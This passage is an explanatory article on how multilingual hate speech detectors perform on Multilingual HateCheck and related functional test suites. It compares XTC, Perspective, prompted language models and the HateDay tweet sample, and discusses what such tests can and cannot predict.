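The results also suggest that what a model learns transfers better between related languages. XTC did fairly well in Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and French, which are all Romance languages, and in the other European languages. It did much worse in Hindi and Arabic.

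The ranking fits this explanation only in part. The model scored highest on Mandarin, which is unrelated to any of the training languages. It scored slightly higher on German, a Germanic language without labelled data, than on French and even than on Portuguese, which did have labelled data. Hindi scored lowest, below Arabic, although Hindi is distantly related to the Romance languages and Arabic is not.

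Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that Mandarin is an exception, and suggest that XLM-R may have seen more Mandarin than Arabic or Hindi in training. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), which introduced XLM-R, supports this. It lists 63.5 GiB of Chinese training text, 28.0 GiB of Arabic and 20.2 GiB of Hindi. The Hindi suite is in Latin letters, and XLM-R had only 0.5 GiB of Hindi in that form, so XTC's poor result in Hindi may have more to do with the script than with the language. The amount of training text explains the Arabic result less well, because XLM-R had nearly as many gigabytes of Arabic as of Dutch (29.3 GiB), though only 2.9 billion tokens (units of text) compared with 5.0 billion for Dutch. The Arabic in MHC is Egyptian, and the published figures do not separate dialects.

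The amount of original training text cannot fully explain the differences between languages either. Before combining the datasets, Röttger and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-T on each one separately. The three models had the same original training, but Mandarin ranked second of the ten languages for the model fine-tuned on Italian, eighth for the one fine-tuned on Spanish, and last for the one fine-tuned on Portuguese. The Italian model did worse on the Italian suite (53.6) than on seven of the others, including German (62.1) and Mandarin (61.8), although it had scored 73.2 on held-out Italian tweets. Arabic and Hindi were among the bottom three for all three models, so the weakness in those languages is more consistent than the strength in Mandarin.

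Barbieri and colleagues had found a similarly irregular pattern when they used XLM-T to classify tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Models trained on Italian, Portuguese or Spanish tweets scored between 60.1 and 65.3 in Arabic but only between 38.6 and 52.5 in French. The test tweets came from different sources and covered different topics, which may have affected the scores more than how closely the languages are related.

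The content of the labelled data can matter more than its language. In *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages* (2022), Röttger, Nozza and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-T on 2,000 Arabic tweets from a dataset collected by searching for terms related to hate between Islamic sects. Average macro F1 was 70 on held-out tweets from the same dataset but 24 on the Arabic part of MHC, where a program that never flags anything gets 23. XTC had scored 59.4 without any labelled Arabic. The same happened with Hindi tweets about Covid and politics, where the scores were 56 on held-out tweets and 24 on MHC.

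The team got much better results by first training the model on 20,000 English examples that people had written to be difficult for detectors. With only 20 labelled tweets added in the target language, the model scored 83 on the Spanish suite, compared with XTC's 69.5. The English examples probably helped because they resemble MHC's cases more closely than ordinary tweets do. But the model scored only 60 in Arabic and 57 in Hindi, close to XTC's scores.

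These results show a persistent weakness in Arabic and Hindi, but they don't establish that distance between languages causes it. Script, dialect, the amount of original training text, the content of the labelled data and the test sentences also differ between languages. One way to isolate the effect of script would be to transliterate the Hindi test sentences into Devanagari and retest XTC.

### Comparison with Google's Perspective

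In February 2022, Röttger and colleagues ran Perspective on the three MHC languages for which it offered an "identity attack" score. This score is meant to identify hateful comments about someone's identity, so it is closer to MHC's definition of hate speech than Perspective's better-known toxicity score. They used 50% as the cut-off for hate.

| Language | Perspective, macro F1 on MHC | XTC, macro F1 on MHC |
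|---|---|---|
| German | 69.5 | 68.9 |
| Italian | 65.4 | 69.6 |
| Portuguese | 65.9 | 68.5 |

The paper's main text states that XTC consistently outperformed Perspective in these languages, but Perspective was actually slightly ahead in German. An appendix more accurately describes the two as about equal in German.

XTC also did better on the held-out tweets, scoring 76.3 against 70.7 in Italian and 73.3 against 64.1 in Portuguese. (The appendix gives XTC's Portuguese score as 84.7, which is its Spanish score.) XTC had an advantage because it had trained on tweets from the same collections.

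The single cut-off may also have disadvantaged Perspective. Judging by its F1 scores, it caught only about 56% of the hateful Italian cases and wrongly flagged about a tenth of the non-hateful ones. In Portuguese, it caught more than 90% of the hateful cases but wrongly flagged nearly two-thirds of the non-hateful ones. A lower cut-off in Italian and a higher one in Portuguese might have improved both results. Researchers can test this only until December 31, 2026, when Google will stop running the service, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

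## What has later work built from the suite and found with it?

### Other ways to write the cases

*HateCheckHIn*, a Hindi suite from the Indian Institute of Technology in Kharagpur, appeared in May 2022, a few weeks before MHC, which would otherwise have been the first suite of its kind outside English. It adapts 28 of HateCheck's 29 tests to Hindi in the Devanagari script, which MHC's Hindi suite does not use, and covers ten groups, including Dalits, Pakistanis and Bangladeshis.

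Six further tests mix scripts and languages, as people often do online. One contains Hindi in Latin letters and another contains English in Devanagari. The team tested Perspective and two versions of multilingual BERT, each trained on a different Hindi dataset. The BERT models recognised 0% and 59% of the hate in Latin-letter Hindi, and Perspective recognised 25%. The model that scored 0% had caught 69% of the hate in the ordinary tests, so the script probably explains most of its failure. However, all 1,130 cases in the six tests are hateful, so a detector that flagged everything would pass them all.

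In *GPT-HATECHECK*, Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) criticise HateCheck's templates for producing simple sentences that differ from the way people write online. The templates also make the same statements about every group, whereas abuse of immigrants, for example, often concerns crime. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, write messages for each combination of group and functional test, except the spelling tests. A second model checked whether each message fit its test. Messages for negated hate had to contain a negation and become hateful once it was removed. Of the 5,874 messages, 4,731 passed the check.

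The messages are more varied than HateCheck's, but some do not fit their tests. Jin and colleagues print the first message for each test without picking the best. The example for reclaimed slurs contains no slur. The example for abuse of unprotected groups calls for eradicating heterosexual people and is labelled "non-hateful", even though sexual orientation is a protected characteristic.

*SEAHateCheck*, published in March 2026, combines the two approaches. It covers Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, and builds on SGHateCheck, which covers Malay, Mandarin, Tamil and Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English). Language models translated 655 English templates, and two translators per language corrected or replaced the translations. Local experts chose the protected groups after consulting each country's laws, instead of relying on a single list based on Western law as MHC does. For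 example, people living with HIV are a protected group in the Philippine and Vietnamese suites but not in the Thai one.

The team also had a language model write another 19,802 cases. Annotators scored samples of these, and of similar cases for SGHateCheck, on several qualities. In all eight languages, the cases scored lowest on whether they fitted their functional test, averaging between 0.44 and 0.70 out of 1. Cases that don't fit their test can still help measure a detector's overall accuracy, but they are poor evidence of which ability it lacks.

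On the translated cases, the best of 12 models was OpenAI's o3, with F1 scores from 80.2 in Thai to 89.0 in Indonesian. Tagalog was the hardest language, with an average F1 score of 66.7, compared with 77.6 for Vietnamese. The paper's abstract describes slang tests as the most difficult, but the suite has no separate test for slang. In the detailed results, accuracy was lowest on the two counter speech tests, which were also among XTC's weakest. Further training on hate speech from social media improved accuracy on these tests in several languages, though it often remained below 50%.

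### Prompted language models

XTC needed thousands of labelled tweets, but a general-purpose language model can attempt the task from written instructions alone. Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025) compared the two approaches in eight languages in *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?* They gave four fairly small multilingual models a variety of prompts. Some defined hate speech, some told the model to reason step by step or to act as a moderator, and some included up to five labelled examples.

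For comparison, they fine-tuned two encoders, models that convert text into numbers for a classifier to use. They trained XLM-T, the basis of XTC, and mDeBERTa on a single dataset per language, then tested all the models on held-out posts and on MHC. The table gives the best macro F1 for each approach.

| Language | Hateful posts in dataset (%) | Held-out posts, encoder | Held-out posts, prompted | MHC, encoder | MHC, prompted |
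|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 11.0 | 51.6 | 55.6 | 26.6 | 84.6 |
| Hindi | 12.3 | 59.2 | 54.9 | 24.9 | 66.0 |
| Arabic | 22.5 | 70.3 | 70.6 | 25.5 | 71.9 |
| Portuguese | 31.5 | 73.2 | 73.7 | 58.9 | 86.6 |
| Spanish | 41.5 | 82.8 | 68.9 | 67.9 | 87.4 |
| Italian | 41.8 | 79.7 | 76.6 | 54.1 | 84.2 |
| German | 42.4 | 80.4 | 77.6 | 74.4 | 89.7 |

The encoders did better than the prompted models on the held-out posts in four of these languages and in Turkish (92.7 against 81.8), which MHC does not cover. On MHC, the prompted models did better in all seven languages. Ghorbanpour and colleagues conclude that prompting generalises better to functional tests.

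However, much of the difference on MHC may come from the encoders' training data. In French, Hindi and Arabic, the encoders scored between 25 and 27, while a program that never flags anything would get 23. These three languages had the lowest shares of hateful posts and only about 2,400 to 2,600 posts for training. The encoders apparently learned to flag very little, which leads to very low scores on a suite where 70% of cases are hateful. They did best in German, where people had written the training posts to mislead detectors. The scores from prompting are also somewhat inflated, because each is the best result from many combinations of model and prompt.

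In 2025, Melis and colleagues tested three small language models on English HateCheck. The best, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, reached a macro F1 of 84.8 but misclassified 93.75% of counter speech cases like "If you say 'I hate gay people,' then you are a bigot!" Larger models may have largely overcome this weakness, since GPT-6 Sol's macro F1 of 97.6 on the same suite means it made few errors of any kind.

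Changing the wording of a prompt can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. When Melis and colleagues told Mistral, another of the three models, that attacks on someone's personality or ideas are not hate speech, its error rate fell from 34.8% to 23.3% on misleading harmless cases but rose from 20.8% to 29.2% on hate with altered spelling.

Language models may also have seen a public test suite's cases in training. Llama 3 scored 84.8 without a definition of hate speech but only 76.7 with HateCheck's definition, and Melis and colleagues suggest that the suite may have leaked into its training data. The evidence is weak, because Llama 3 also flagged more harmless cases when it had a definition, which could explain the drop. But MHC has been public since 2022, so the same doubt applies to any newer model that does well on it.

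On MHC, the prompted models did worst in Hindi, as XTC did, and the Latin script is again a possible reason. Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026), in *Unseen Harm*, offer some evidence from Urdu, a close relative of Hindi written in both a Perso-Arabic script and Latin letters. They had five language models label posts in the Perso-Arabic script and then label their own English translations. Between 15.9% and 31.6% of the labels changed. The models labeled between 2.4% and 9.9% of posts normal in Urdu but hateful or offensive in English.

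Translation changes the language as well as the script, so these figures do not isolate the effect of script. The models' labels were more consistent for a dataset in Latin-letter Urdu, which suggests that Latin letters don't necessarily make the task harder for current language models. But this result comes from one dataset with different posts, and consistent labels can still be wrong.

### From test cases to a day of tweets

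Researchers can use HateDay, the random sample of tweets that Röttger helped to create, to check more directly how well functional tests predict a model's performance on ordinary posts. Tonneau and colleagues drew 20,000 tweets posted on September 21, 2022, for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral.

The team then tested Perspective, up to five of the most downloaded public detectors for each language or country, and two prompted language models with 8 billion parameters. They tested these systems on the tweets, on existing academic datasets and, for the six languages available, on HateCheck and MHC. These tests produced the average precision scores mentioned earlier of 9.4% on the tweets, 40% on the academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck and MHC.

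Average precision measures how well a detector ranks texts from most to least likely to be hateful. Each hateful text in the ranking is given a score, which is the share of texts up to and including that one that are hateful. Average precision is the mean of these shares. If a list of ten texts has two hateful ones, ranked first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 75%.

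A random ranking would score about 70% on the functional tests but only 0.7% on the tweets, so the detectors' scores have very different baselines.

A detector's precision depends heavily on how rare hate is. Suppose a detector flags 80% of hateful texts and 5% of other texts. If 70% of the texts are hateful, its precision is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.015), or 97%. If only 0.7% are hateful, its precision is 0.0056 / (0.0056 + 0.0497), or 10%. The detector's error rates are the same in both settings, but in the second it raises about nine false alarms for every hateful text it flags.

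Much of the fall from 87.2% to 9.4% could therefore occur even if the tweets were no harder to classify. It is hard to say how much, because different adjustments for chance give opposite answers. The detectors scored about 13 times as high as a random ranking on the tweets, but 1.2 times as high on the functional tests. But they covered 57% of the distance between a random and a perfect score on the functional tests, and 9% on the tweets. AUC would be a better basis for comparison because it does not depend on the share of hateful texts.

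Tonneau and colleagues conclude that functional tests and academic datasets greatly overestimate performance in real use. Their warning is right for anyone who might read 87.2% as a forecast, since a platform has to deal with hate at its actual frequency. They estimate that moderators who reviewed the highest-scoring 1% of tweets would find only 20% to 40% of the hate in most languages and countries. To find more than 80%, moderators would have to review at least 10% of all tweets, or about 5.1 million a day in English.

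The results are limited to one platform on one day and to detectors from 2024 or earlier. The samples also contain few hateful tweets, from 31 for Kenya to 430 for India. The method put the two prompted models at a disadvantage because their score for a tweet was the share of three attempts in which they called it hateful. That allows only four values, which leaves thousands of tweets tied.

### Do the suites identify the better detector?

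Functional tests could help someone choose between detectors even if they cannot forecast a detector's precision on real posts. HateDay's detailed results allow a check of this for Perspective and the public detectors in six languages. In 41 of the 48 possible pairs of detectors within a language, the detector with the higher average precision on the functional tests also had the higher average precision on the tweets. The academic datasets predicted the better detector in 35 pairs.

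The advantage over academic datasets depends heavily on Perspective, which was the best detector on tweets in five of the six languages. Without it, the functional tests predicted 22 of the remaining 28 pairs correctly and the academic datasets predicted 20, which is nearly the same. The pairs also overlap, and many differences on tweets are within the margin of error. Still, the functional tests appear to be a reasonable guide to which detector is better in a given language.

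The clearest exception is English. A Facebook detector trained on examples that people had written to be difficult scored 98.7% on HateCheck, the highest of the six detectors tested. It came fourth on English tweets with 4.2%, behind Perspective with 10.1%, and fifth on the separate sample of US tweets. Its training data probably resembled HateCheck more than it resembled ordinary tweets.

The suites are a much poorer guide to how well one detector works in different languages. The table gives Perspective's average precision as a percentage.

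| Language | HateCheck or MHC | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| French | 96.9 | 37.7 |
| Spanish | 96.0 | 34.1 |
| German | 96.0 | 18.8 |
| Portuguese | 94.6 | 14.5 |
| Arabic | 89.6 | 10.2 |
| English | 95.1 | 10.1 |

Arabic has the lowest score on the functional tests and nearly the lowest on tweets. But English and French differ by less than two points on the functional tests and by more than 27 on tweets. Differences in how common hate is and in whom it targets could each explain part of this.

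### Different targets, shared mistakes

The targets differ partly because the two projects define hate differently. Attacks on political groups, which count as hate in HateDay but not in MHC, make up 66% of the hate in HateDay's German sample. A detector that followed MHC's definition perfectly would miss all of these attacks.

In ten of the 12 samples, political hate was over-represented among the tweets that detectors missed. That cannot explain all the low scores, because the best detector had an average precision of only 10.2% on the Arabic sample, which contains no political hate.

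Tonneau and colleagues also compared the targets of hate in each sample with the targets that academic datasets cover. The closer the match, the better the best detector tended to do, with a correlation of 0.76 across the 12 samples. They found no significant correlation between its performance and the amount of labelled data. These findings fit the results for XTC, which suggested that the content of labelled data can matter more than its language or quantity. They also show a limitation of MHC's design, which gives every group the same number of cases. This makes groups easy to compare, but real hate is not spread evenly among them.

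Detectors make some of the errors on tweets that MHC tests for. On average, 32.3% of the 50 tweets that detectors ranked highest in each sample were offensive but not hateful. MHC's tests for harmless swearing and for abuse of individuals can reveal this confusion, but not how often it will occur in practice. Offensive tweets were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language or country.

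Detectors also gave high scores to neutral tweets that mentioned someone else's hate speech, such as one asking whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians subhuman. This closely resembles the failure on counter speech in MHC. The functional tests identified a problem that occurs in real posts, even though test scores were a poor indicator of overall precision.

Other errors are outside MHC's scope. Many of the neutral tweets with high scores were replies that might have been hateful, but the annotators could not tell without the rest of the conversation. MHC contains only texts that make sense on their own, so it cannot test whether a detector uses context.

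### Reuse in a general benchmark

The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) uses MHC to compare models that convert texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that other programs can use to search or classify the texts. Its MultiHateClassification task combines MHC with the English HateCheck. The dataset card for *multi-hatecheck* on Hugging Face lists 11 languages and between 10,000 and 100,000 entries. The original suites have 40,310 cases in total.

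Classifying texts from their embeddings normally involves training a small classifier on labelled examples. The card lists only test data, and MHC has no separate training set. If a tester splits the suites' cases at random into training and test sets, sentences that differ only in the group name will end up in both. The classifier could then get many test cases right by recognising the template. Keeping all cases from a template in the same set would prevent this, and MHC's published data identify the template for each case.

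Reporting one overall score would also defeat the suite's diagnostic purpose. Labelling every MHC case hateful gives 69.7% accuracy, and a classifier could score far above that while still mistaking most counter speech for hate.
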